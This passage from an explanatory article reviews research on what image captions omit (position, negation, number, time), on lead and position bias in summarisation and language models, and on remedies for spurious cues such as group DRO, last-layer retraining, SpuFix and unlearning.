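| COCO captions, by paid workers | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Training data of LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Training data of Molmo, an open model from 2024 | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The 0.1% for position covers only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so spatial language as a whole is presumably more common. Kamath and colleagues left out "on" because it mostly appears in captions in phrases such as "on sale".

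Grice's maxims can't explain the whole table. COCO's workers mentioned position and number far more often than LAION's caption writers did, though they weren't told to. A likely reason is that they were trying to describe a picture, while many alt-text writers were trying to sell something. COCO's rate for time is low partly because workers were told not to describe what might have happened before or after.

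### How far the models fell behind people

Kamath and colleagues then adapted four existing tests in which a model has to pick the right caption or give the right number. The position test has 412 pictures, each showing two household objects, and the number test has 507 pictures, each showing two to ten things. The negation test has 800 pictures and the time test has 200. Pairs of expert annotators got everything right.

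| Model | Position | Negation | Number | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 50.0% |
| CLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 30.6% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| CLIP, large (ViT-g/14) | 28.4% | 12.7% | 59.0% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 37.6% | 33.4% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7% | 28.4% | 48.9% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 41.3% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
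| Qwen2-VL | 98.3% | 56.1% | 85.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 22.2% | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 97.0% |

The open-source models scored an average of 54 points below people. The CLIP models, trained on LAION, were more than 60 points behind, and the better of two Molmo models was 27 behind.

CLIP scores much worse than guessing on a test of negation because it ignores the word "not". Each picture in the test came with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red". Three captions were false because they named an attribute the object had, and the fourth, the right answer, named one it lacked. A model that ignores the "not" picks the caption whose attribute best fits the picture, so the better it recognises attributes, the more often it is wrong. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy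 on these captions was about 100% minus its accuracy at recognising the attributes.

The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to today's best models. Several of them scored nearly perfectly on position, but negation remained hard. GPT-4o scored slightly below chance on negation, while o1, which reasons at length before it answers, got almost two thirds right.

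### More captions of the same kind

Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale would help by comparing 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion LAION pairs. Errors on ImageNet fall steeply as models and datasets grow. Errors on position and time did not fall at all, and the error rate on negation fell very slightly, to about 87%. Scale did reduce errors on number, the most common of the four in LAION, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation if the trend continued.

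This makes sense if writers' habits stay the same, because a collection ten times as large still mentions position in about one caption in a thousand. But the result applies to CLIP models trained on LAION, not to every kind of model. The larger LLaVA-1.5 beat the smaller one by 24 points on position.

Speakers of different languages notice different things in a picture, so captions from other languages might have filled the gaps. Kamath and colleagues tested a small CLIP model trained partly on captions translated into English. It scored 4 points higher than the ordinary small CLIP on negation, but 3 points lower on position, 7 lower on time and 20 lower on number. They conclude that speakers of all languages leave out this information. One model is weak evidence for that, particularly as the pictures in the number test came from LAION, which may have favoured the ordinary CLIP. Counting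 the keywords in the original captions in each language would test the claim directly.

### Rare words or an easy objective?

Other researchers blame CLIP's failures on its training objective. CLIP sees a batch of pictures and captions and has to match each picture to its own caption. If s(x, t) is the model's score for how well caption t fits picture x, the probability it gives to the right caption for picture i is

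$$p_i = \frac{e^{\,s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,s(x_i,t_j)/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and τ is a number that controls how strongly the best score stands out. A picture's pull on the weights is again proportional to 1 − p_i.

Suppose one caption in a batch reads "a mug left of a plate" and the others describe shoes and beaches. A model that recognises mugs and plates can give the correct caption a probability of 99% without using the word "left", so training on that picture hardly changes the model's weights. If the batch also contained "a mug right of a plate", each of the two captions would get about 50%, and the model would have to learn the difference to do better. A batch almost never contains such a similar caption by chance. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this effect, and note that captions tend to mention position or number only after the details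 that already identify the picture.

Even 0.1% of LAION-2B's 2.3 billion pairs is more than 2 million captions, compared with about 1,300 photographs for a typical ImageNet class, so the problem can't be a shortage of examples in absolute terms. Kamath and colleagues argue that these words are harder to learn than colours because "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", while black shoes and a black horse are much the same colour. Their argument holds for "before" but less so for "left of", which describes the same arrangement whatever the objects are.

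The generative models, LLaVA and Molmo, learn to predict every word of a text from the picture and the words before it, so they can't ignore "left" as easily as CLIP can. They did better than CLIP, and Kamath and colleagues link this to the keywords being more common in the models' training data. But the keyword frequencies don't match the scores closely. Mentions of position are twice as common in LLaVA's data as in Molmo's, yet Molmo scored far higher on position. Molmo also trained on the coordinates of objects, which the keyword count leaves out. Information about time is nearly as rare in Molmo's data as in LAION, at 0.3% against 0.2%, but Molmo scored 80.5% on time and CLIP between 52% and 59%. Molmo is built on a language model, which had probably learned what "before" and "after" mean from ordinary text.

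Kamath and colleagues also trained the larger LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, of which either 6.9% or 39% involved counting. Its score on the number test rose from 49.8% to 50.7% with the first set and to 54.4% with the second. This suggests that the frequency of counting examples matters, but the gap between the last two scores is about 19 test pictures, and the added counting examples were direct questions about how many things a picture shows.

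Rarity and the training objective probably work together, because an uncommon word has even less effect when the objective seldom rewards a model for using it. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train both kinds of model on the same two sets of captions, one ordinary and one rich in the missing information, and start both from the same language model or from none.

### Asking for what captions omit

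If people leave position out of captions because nobody needs it, they should include it when asked. Kamath and colleagues tested this by having paid workers caption the same 100 COCO pictures under four sets of instructions. Captions had to be at least eight words long, with no upper limit. The table shows how many captions out of 100 contained each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
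| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO's | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5's, which ask for counts and relative positions | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Those of PixMo, Molmo's own caption collection, which ask for counts and positions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New ones, which ask for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Kamath and colleagues say that LLaVA's and PixMo's instructions produced two to three times more counting and spatial language. That is right for position, but mentions of number less than doubled. The largest changes came from asking for negation and time, which people otherwise almost never mention. The pictures were the same throughout, so the instructions caused the differences, and the writers were clearly able to express this information.

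Asking for longer captions did not have the same effect, because workers wrote more of what they were already inclined to write. When they had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, 10 of 50 captions mentioned position and 25 mentioned number, about twice the earlier rates, but none used negation or mentioned time.

A machine that writes captions needs the same instructions and may still get the details wrong. GPT-4 wrote many of LLaVA's training texts. Kamath and colleagues found that many of the counts and positions GPT-4 gave were false, such as "left of" where it should have written "right of". The estimates for LLaVA's data exclude these errors, but LLaVA still learned from them.

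### Main facts first

Newspaper writers put the main facts first, in an order known as the inverted pyramid, so that readers can stop at any point without missing much. A program that summarises news can therefore use a sentence's position in the article as a strong cue to its importance.

Until language models took over the task, many summarisers were extractive, which means they picked whole sentences from the article. Researchers usually score a summary with ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases it shares with a summary written by a person. Copying the opening of a news article gets a ROUGE score that is hard to beat, but the opening sometimes leaves out the main news. One article in the CNN/Daily Mail dataset begins "Standing up for what you believe. What does it cost you?", and only later reports that an Indiana pizza shop closed after an online threat.

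In *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018) tested how much summarization programs depend on where sentences appear in an article. They shuffled the sentences of every training article, then tested the trained model on articles in their normal order. Each score is the percentage of two-word phrases in the human summary that also appear in the program's summary.

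| Texts | Copying the opening | Trained in normal order | Trained on shuffled sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| News from the DUC competitions | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| Medical articles | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 |
| Personal stories on Reddit | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Office meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

On all three news collections, the model trained on shuffled articles did worse than copying the opening. Shuffling made no real difference for personal stories or meetings, which have no convention of putting the important sentences first. Medical articles also follow a regular order, though their important sentences aren't at the start.

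On CNN/Daily Mail, the normally trained model took 58% of its sentences from the opening of the article. Kedzie and colleagues also removed all the nouns from the model's input, in both training and testing. The score fell by 0.1 points on CNN/Daily Mail and by 1.7 points on meetings, where it was only 5.5 with the nouns included. The small drop on CNN/Daily Mail means that the model can't have been relying much on what the articles were about.

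Shuffling an article's sentences destroys its flow as well as their original positions. Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) therefore varied the sentence order in several ways, in both training and testing, in *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization via Multi-Stage Training*. The table gives the average of three ROUGE scores for their model on CNN/Daily Mail.

| Trained on articles in | Tested in normal order | Tested in random order | Tested in reverse order |
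| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal order | 33.85 | 26.18 | 20.71 |
| Random order | 30.88 | 29.70 | 29.79 |
| Reverse order | 21.35 | 26.32 | 33.59 |
| No training, always the first three sentences | 32.68 | 22.81 | 17.94 |

A model trained on reversed articles did as well on reversed articles as a model trained on normal articles did on normal ones, so it was using position and didn't need the text to flow. The model trained on normal articles scored 20.71 on reversed ones, lower than the 22.81 for three random sentences (measured by taking the first three sentences of a shuffled article).

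The model trained on shuffled articles shows how much can be learned from content alone. When tested on shuffled articles, it beat a random choice by 6.9 points, while the normal model beat a random choice by 3.4. The normal model had learned about half as much from content about which sentences matter, even though it could have learned the rest from the same articles. It had learned the easy cue, sentence position, in place of some of the harder one, content, much as in the experiments on simplicity.

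The models also relied on the opening more than the human summaries justified. Grenander and colleagues' model took about 70% of its sentences from the first three in an article, while the selection that best matched the human summaries took 27% from there. On the 100 test articles whose important sentences came latest, the model scored 21.6, about half the 42.2 for the best selection. Extra training meant to spread its choices over the article reduced that share only to 65%. *Neural Document Summarization by Jointly Learning to Score and Select Sentences* (2018) reports a similar exaggeration in another model. That model took 81% of its sentences from the first three, although only 51% of the sentences marked for selection in training were among the first five.

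*Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that a summariser trained on CNN/Daily Mail still favoured the first tenth of articles in XSum, a news collection whose summaries depend much less on the opening.

### Position in language models' summaries

Language models summarise articles in their own words, so researchers first have to work out which sentences of the article each statement came from. Earlier studies mostly looked for shared phrases. Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, checked this method against professional annotators' judgements on XSum and found that half of the sentences it picked were right. A model that reads a summary sentence and an article sentence together and scores how close they are in meaning was right 78% of the time.

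Rahimi and colleagues used the better method on five language models. On a scale from 0 at the start of an article to 1 at the end, the human summaries in CNN/Daily Mail drew on sentences at 0.32 on average, while the models' averages were between 0.36 and 0.42. The models therefore still favoured the first half, but less than people did. The researchers see this as a sensible response to how articles are built. Drawing on later sentences isn't better in itself, though, since they may contain less important details. The models were also small or old, with GPT-3.5 the best known.

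*Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) found earlier that GPT-3.5 had little position bias on most datasets, but that language models were strongly biased towards the article's opening when writing one-sentence summaries for XSum. Rahimi and colleagues found no such bias on XSum, perhaps because the two studies used different methods to trace summaries back to the articles.

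A model that summarises several articles at once may give more weight to the first. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one for, one against and one neutral), each in all six orders. The summaries scored slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Order had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual support. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also found that the order of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles made little difference to shared wording.

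*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and traced each sentence to the chapters it described. The models emphasised the ends of the books more than Wikipedia's editors did. A habit copied from newspapers would have favoured the beginnings, so something else must cause the emphasis on endings.

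Position also affects how models answer questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents with each question and put the one containing the answer in one of five positions. In English, the smallest model's accuracy differed by 6.8 points between the best and worst positions. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 2.1 points, small enough to be chance. But *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on conflicting evidence, and all of them, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave more weight to earlier evidence. Models seem to find it easier to pick out one relevant document than to weigh several fairly.

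None of these experiments traces a current model's preference to newspaper style. The closest suggestion is about search models, which turn documents into lists of numbers and tend to represent the opening of a document better than the rest. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) cites earlier work that attributes this tendency to the inverted pyramid and to the same kind of training that CLIP uses.

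### Added cues and missing information

Like the angler's hand, the opening sentence of a news article is easy to detect and does accompany what the model is trained to find, but the model relies on it too much. The same two tests can be used here. Grenander and colleagues ran something close to a cue-only test when they put a sentence from an unrelated article at the top, which lowered their model's score from 33.85 to 31.71. Reversing the order of the article's sentences is a cue-absent test, since the important sentences are still there but no longer come first.

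The missing "left of" differs from the angler's pose, which is a misleading cue that a network can add to its score for "tench". Training on captions that omit position doesn't teach a network to score "a mug left of a plate" above "a mug right of a plate", so its answer is close to a guess. Heatmaps and searches for suspicious features can't reveal this problem, because there is no feature to find. A tester has to think of the missing distinction first and then write two captions that differ only in that distinction.

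A gap next to a cue can still produce systematic mistakes. CLIP has learned what "red" looks like but not how "not" changes its meaning, so it reliably chooses the wrong caption for a red car. Selective reporting can also create a false cue by itself, as with the green bananas.

Photographers leave things out too. Few people photograph a chair lying on its side, and classifiers from 2019 did badly on such pictures even though they contained no misleading objects. Kamath and colleagues noticed that most counts in their captions were of two things, partly because few of the COCO pictures contained more than two of anything. Better instructions to caption writers can't fix that shortage, which requires different photographs.

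## Whether more data or retraining removes the cue

Developers who suspect that a model relies on a cue can change the data, the training or the finished model. Most of these remedies work only if someone has already identified the cue, and several also need labels showing which pictures contain it.

### Scoring the worst group

Average accuracy hides errors on the rare pictures that break the usual pattern, so researchers divide the test pictures into groups by class and cue, and report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. If D_g is the set of test pictures in group g, this worst-group accuracy is

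$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

In the earlier tench example, hands appeared in 70% of the tench photographs and 5% of the others. The table divides 1,000 such test pictures into groups.

| Group | Pictures | Model using hand and fish shape | Model using fish shape only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tench with a hand | 350 | 100% | 90% |
| Tench without a hand | 150 | 90% | 90% |
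| Something else with a hand | 25 | 0% | 97% |
| Something else without a hand | 475 | 97% | 97% |
| **Average accuracy** | 1,000 | 94.6% | 93.5% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 90% |

The model that uses the hand scores one point higher on average than the one that doesn't, but 90 points lower in the worst group. Even a model that does well in all four groups could rely on a cue that nobody listed.

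### Larger models and larger training sets

Scaling up is the only remedy that doesn't require knowing what the cue is. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that match pictures to text, as CLIP does. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion samples.

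ImageNet measured their general accuracy, and two other tests, CelebA and UrbanCars, measured their worst-group accuracy. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the cue. The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures with two cues, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

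| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to be newer and to have better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars it scored 4.2 points lower on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. The 26 comparisons come from only 11 sets of models, so many share a model. This is good evidence that size doesn't reliably help with two cues at once, but weak evidence that it does harm.

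They also credit careful selection of training data with gains of up to 25 points. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. However, most of the models trained on the filtered dataset seem to come from a single family, so their design may explain part of the gap. In another comparison from the same results, models trained on DataComp's filtered billion and on an unfiltered billion from the same source both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, though the filtered group did better on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%).

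Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether larger training sets help ImageNet classifiers with cues such as the hummingbird's feeder. On Spurious ImageNet, their cue-only test, ConvNeXt-L's score rose from 0.803 to 0.910 (1 is perfect) when it was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags. Two CLIP-based classifiers trained on 2 billion captioned web pictures scored about the same or lower, at 0.912 and 0.879. The labels for the cues may therefore have helped more than the number of pictures did. Even with these labels, the classes "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

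### More pictures from the same source

Enlarging a test set makes the measured accuracy more precise, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative source. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, give the expected squared error of a measured accuracy as

$$\text{MSE} = E[\rho^2]\cdot\frac{N-1}{n}\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)\cdot\sigma^2$$

Here N is the number of pictures the model could be given, n is the number in the test set, and σ² measures how much the model's correctness varies between pictures. The important quantity is ρ, the correlation between whether a picture is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, so the error shrinks as n grows. Search engines and photographers don't sample at random, and nobody can estimate ρ from the test set alone. Without knowing ρ, the best upper limit we can put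 on the error is the same however many pictures the test set contains.

In the tench example, testing the model that uses both cues on 1,000 pictures would give an accuracy of 94.6%, plus or minus about 1.4 points. Testing it on a million pictures from the same source would reduce the margin to 0.04 points. The same model is right 63% of the time in the app where people hold up everything they want to identify.

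Goldman and Tsotsos also calculate that a tester might need half of all possible pictures to get within 5 points of the true accuracy. They assume a correlation of 0.1, which their own formulas rule out unless the test set already contains about 1% of all possible pictures. They show that a large test set doesn't guarantee that the measured accuracy will hold elsewhere, but they don't show that the measured figure is usually far off.

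Their argument is about testing, but training has a similar problem. Adding more pictures from the anglers' source only moves the tench classifier's weight on the hand closer to 3.79, the best value for that source. Results from Sarridis and colleagues provide a rough check of this, because four of their training sets are unfiltered web collections of the same kind and of increasing size.

| Pictures in the collection | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
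| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

Models trained on the smallest collection recognise almost nothing, so the early gains on UrbanCars may only mean that the models learned what cars look like. Between 1 billion and 12.8 billion pictures, general accuracy rose by 21 points but the UrbanCars score didn't improve. The CelebA score rose by 29 points, so more data of the same kind can help with one cue and not another. These scores are averages over models of different designs, and a proper test would train one design on all four collections.

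### Balancing the data

A dataset builder who knows the cue can break its link with the label. ObjectNet's makers assigned rooms and rotations at random during collection, and the revised caption instructions filled gaps in a similar way. Builders can also add examples afterwards. The second version of VQA, a dataset of questions about pictures, pairs each question with another picture that has a different answer, so the question alone is less useful for predicting the answer.

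Another approach removes every example that a simple model can easily solve, so nobody has to identify the cue. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes the result as an arms race. For example, early models scored 47% on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, but later ones reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that larger models find subtler cues. Better understanding would also raise the score, so we can't tell from the rise alone which happened.

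Their main argument is that balancing can't stop at a safe point. Suppose a dataset of reviews contains four texts:

- "very good" (positive)
- "not bad" (positive)
- "very bad" (negative)
- "not good" (negative)

Suppose each word in a small sentiment dataset appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still memorise word pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Adding each text again with the opposite label would balance the pairs too, but the texts would then give no information about the label. The same happens in any dataset where every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest text.

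Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that models need some of these correlations. People leave much unsaid, so a reader has to assume, for instance, that someone who received a gift was pleased. Such assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer to give models more examples of negation, sarcasm and other contexts that change a word's meaning, and to let models decline to answer. RoBERTa classified "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, although a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the writer liked the film.

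A dataset builder can equalise how often hands appear across classes and leave every other correlation alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that such partial balancing removes some cues and can help models generalise. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they don't want a model to fall back on a default. Their argument is strongest against automatic filters that treat every easy pattern as a fault. Eisenstein's conclusion that spuriousness depends on knowledge of the task also counts against such filters, since somebody has to decide which correlations to break.

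### Training for the worst group

If the data stay unbalanced, developers can change what training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which 25 pictures in 1,000 contribute little. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ for the loss and P_g for the examples in group g. The algorithm keeps giving more weight to the groups on which the network does badly. It needs a group label for every training example, so someone must know the cue and record which examples contain it.

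In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this on CelebA, on MultiNLI with negation as the cue, and on Waterbirds. They made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
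| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO alone made no difference on CelebA. A large network can fit every training image, including the exceptions, so the loss falls to almost zero in all groups and the worst group no longer stands out. Early stopping prevents this, and a strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets. Early stopping doesn't work without group DRO. Ordinary training with early stopping reached 6.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, because the network fit the other groups at the expense of the smallest one.

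### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network, including its features, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the features are often good enough already. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against plain grey backgrounds.

| Share of training pictures where the background matches the bird | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
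| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The networks recognised birds about equally well once the background was removed, so they had the core feature, but the background outweighed it. These networks had first been trained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit above a harder object, much like the pictures Shah and colleagues used. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the pictures, the networks' features still contained enough information to recognise the harder object. When it matched in every picture, the features did not contain enough information to tell cars from trucks, the hardest pair.

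Their remedy keeps the features φ_j but replaces the weights w_kj that turn them into logits, fitting new ones on a small set in which all groups are equally large. In the tench example, hands would be as common with other things as with tench in this set, so the weight on the hand would fall from 3.79 to zero and the weight on the fish shape would stay at 5.67. This would turn the first model in the opening table into the second.

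The following results, for a ResNet-50 or BERT network, were among the best of their time. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of social groups are the cue for "toxic". (Some figures differ from the previous table because they come from differently tuned runs.)

| Dataset | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Last layer retrained, worst group | Average accuracy before and after retraining |
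| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as group DRO while using far fewer group labels. The loss in average accuracy is expected when a model stops using a cue that works on most pictures.

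Retraining only the last layer can't add features that the network lacks. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified only 21.4% of pictures by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

The method also needs a balanced set, which *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes as a small dataset unaffected by the cue. Assembling one requires knowing what the cue is. Later studies seemed to remove the need for a balanced set, because retraining sometimes helped even when the new set was as unbalanced as the original.

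Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why. They varied the balance of the training set and the retraining set separately, from minority groups one twentieth the size of the majority to equal sizes. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the second set was better balanced than the first. They conclude that the earlier successes came mainly from hidden balancing. One method, automatic feature reweighting, gives a retraining example the weight

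$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where p̂_i is the probability the first model gave to the right answer, β corrects for class size and γ sets the strength. In the tench example, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.998 for a typical held tench and 0.41 for a spanner in somebody's hand. If γ is 4 and the classes are equally large, the spanner counts about ten times as much. Nobody has to label the hands, but the method assumes that the first model's mistakes mostly come from the cue. A mislabelled picture would get a high weight too.

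Equal groups aren't always best, either. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

### Subtracting a marked cue

SpuFix, the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, needs no retraining. Their component analysis had already split each logit into contributions a_{k,l}(x), and people had marked the components that respond to a cue. If S_k is the set of marked components for class k, the corrected logit is

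$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{a_{k,l}(x),\,0\}$$

SpuFix subtracts whatever a marked component adds to the score and leaves negative contributions alone. It subtracts less when the cue is more common, because each component measures the difference from the class's average picture. If a feeder adds 2 points and appears in 15% of hummingbird pictures, the average already includes 0.3 points, so SpuFix subtracts the other 1.7. In the earlier tench example, fingers add 2 points and appear in three quarters of the pictures, so it subtracts only 0.5. A picture of bare hands would still score 1.5 for tench, above the competing class's 1. The method is therefore better suited to cues that appear in a minority of a class's pictures.

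SpuFix raised the cue score from 0.630 to 0.763 on the robust network whose components people had marked, and lowered its test accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors were on pictures where cropping had removed the object, so the network could only have been right by using the cue.

To apply SpuFix to another classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in its features that varies most closely with the marked component. The gains on these other classifiers were much smaller: from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L, from 0.882 to 0.907 for VOLO-D5, and from 0.912 to 0.914 for a CLIP-based classifier. The test is also biased towards SpuFix, because the team found the test photographs using the same components that SpuFix suppresses.

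### Unlearning backgrounds

A vision-language model has no fixed list of classes whose logits a developer could correct this way. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead trains the model further to break links between objects and backgrounds. The most successful version of its method, PURGE, finds cues with a language model and an object detector, as SpurLens does. Pictures of the object without the cue form the retain set, and pictures of the cue without the object form the forget set. Training then minimises

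$$-E_{\text{retain}}\big[\log P_\theta(\text{yes})\big] + \frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,E_{\text{forget}}\Big[\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{P_\theta(\text{yes})}{P_{0}(\text{yes})}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

where P_0 is the original model's probability of saying that the object is present, and λ and β control the strength and sharpness of the penalty. The first term rewards the model for recognising the object without its usual surroundings. The second penalises a "yes" when only the surroundings are there, and fades as the model becomes less likely to say "yes" than it was originally.

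This version reduced the rate of false "yes" answers from 56.0% to 19.8% on pictures that contained the cue but not the object. On the method's own test set, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA 1.6 and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen 3.5.

Every retained picture lacks the cue and every forgotten one has it, so a model could learn the opposite shortcut, answering "no" whenever it detects the cue and missing the object in its usual setting. The paper's count of new errors suggests that this seldom happened. On a benchmark of 2,400 questions about spurious cues, LLaVA corrected 464 of its earlier errors and made 18 new ones. However, that count implies an accuracy of 78.3%, but another table gives 71.9% for what appears to be the same model and benchmark, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

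### Searching for unknown cues

Except for scaling and automatic filtering or reweighting, these remedies require someone to identify the cue first. Most automatic methods for finding cues look for groups of pictures that a classifier gets wrong, so they need a classification task with right answers. But searching a photo library for "person" produces a ranking, and there are no labels to show which photograph should come first.

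Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, describe a method for such cases.

1. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, for example one of faces.
2. A language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and a program merges those with the same meaning.
3. The vision-language model under test ranks the pictures by how well they match a query.
4. The program compares how often each description appears among the top-ranked pictures and in the whole collection.

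The measure of association is the difference between those two frequencies. Parent and colleagues repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples and keep the differences that are reliably above or below zero.

A biased captioner need not ruin the result. If it mentions a smile in a share α of the pictures that contain one and a share β of those that don't, the expected difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

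If α is 60% and β is 10%, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 10 points, in the right direction. This assumes that the captioner is equally reliable on top-ranked pictures and on the rest. If the top-ranked faces are larger or sharper, the captioner might detect more smiles there and create a difference that the ranking didn't cause.

When Parent and colleagues searched a collection of faces for "person", the results from one model, AIMv2, over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling faces by 12.3. All the pictures showed people, so the query does not explain these differences. The team then checked 15 associations across several models on a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction as in the first.

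They also used the descriptions to predict which pictures would rank in the top 5%. With 16 descriptions, the average AUC was 0.93. This shows that the descriptions are closely related to the ranking, but core features would also predict it. A necklace, for instance, should help a picture match "jewelry". SPELUNKA doesn't identify which associations are harmful, so a person still has to review the list.

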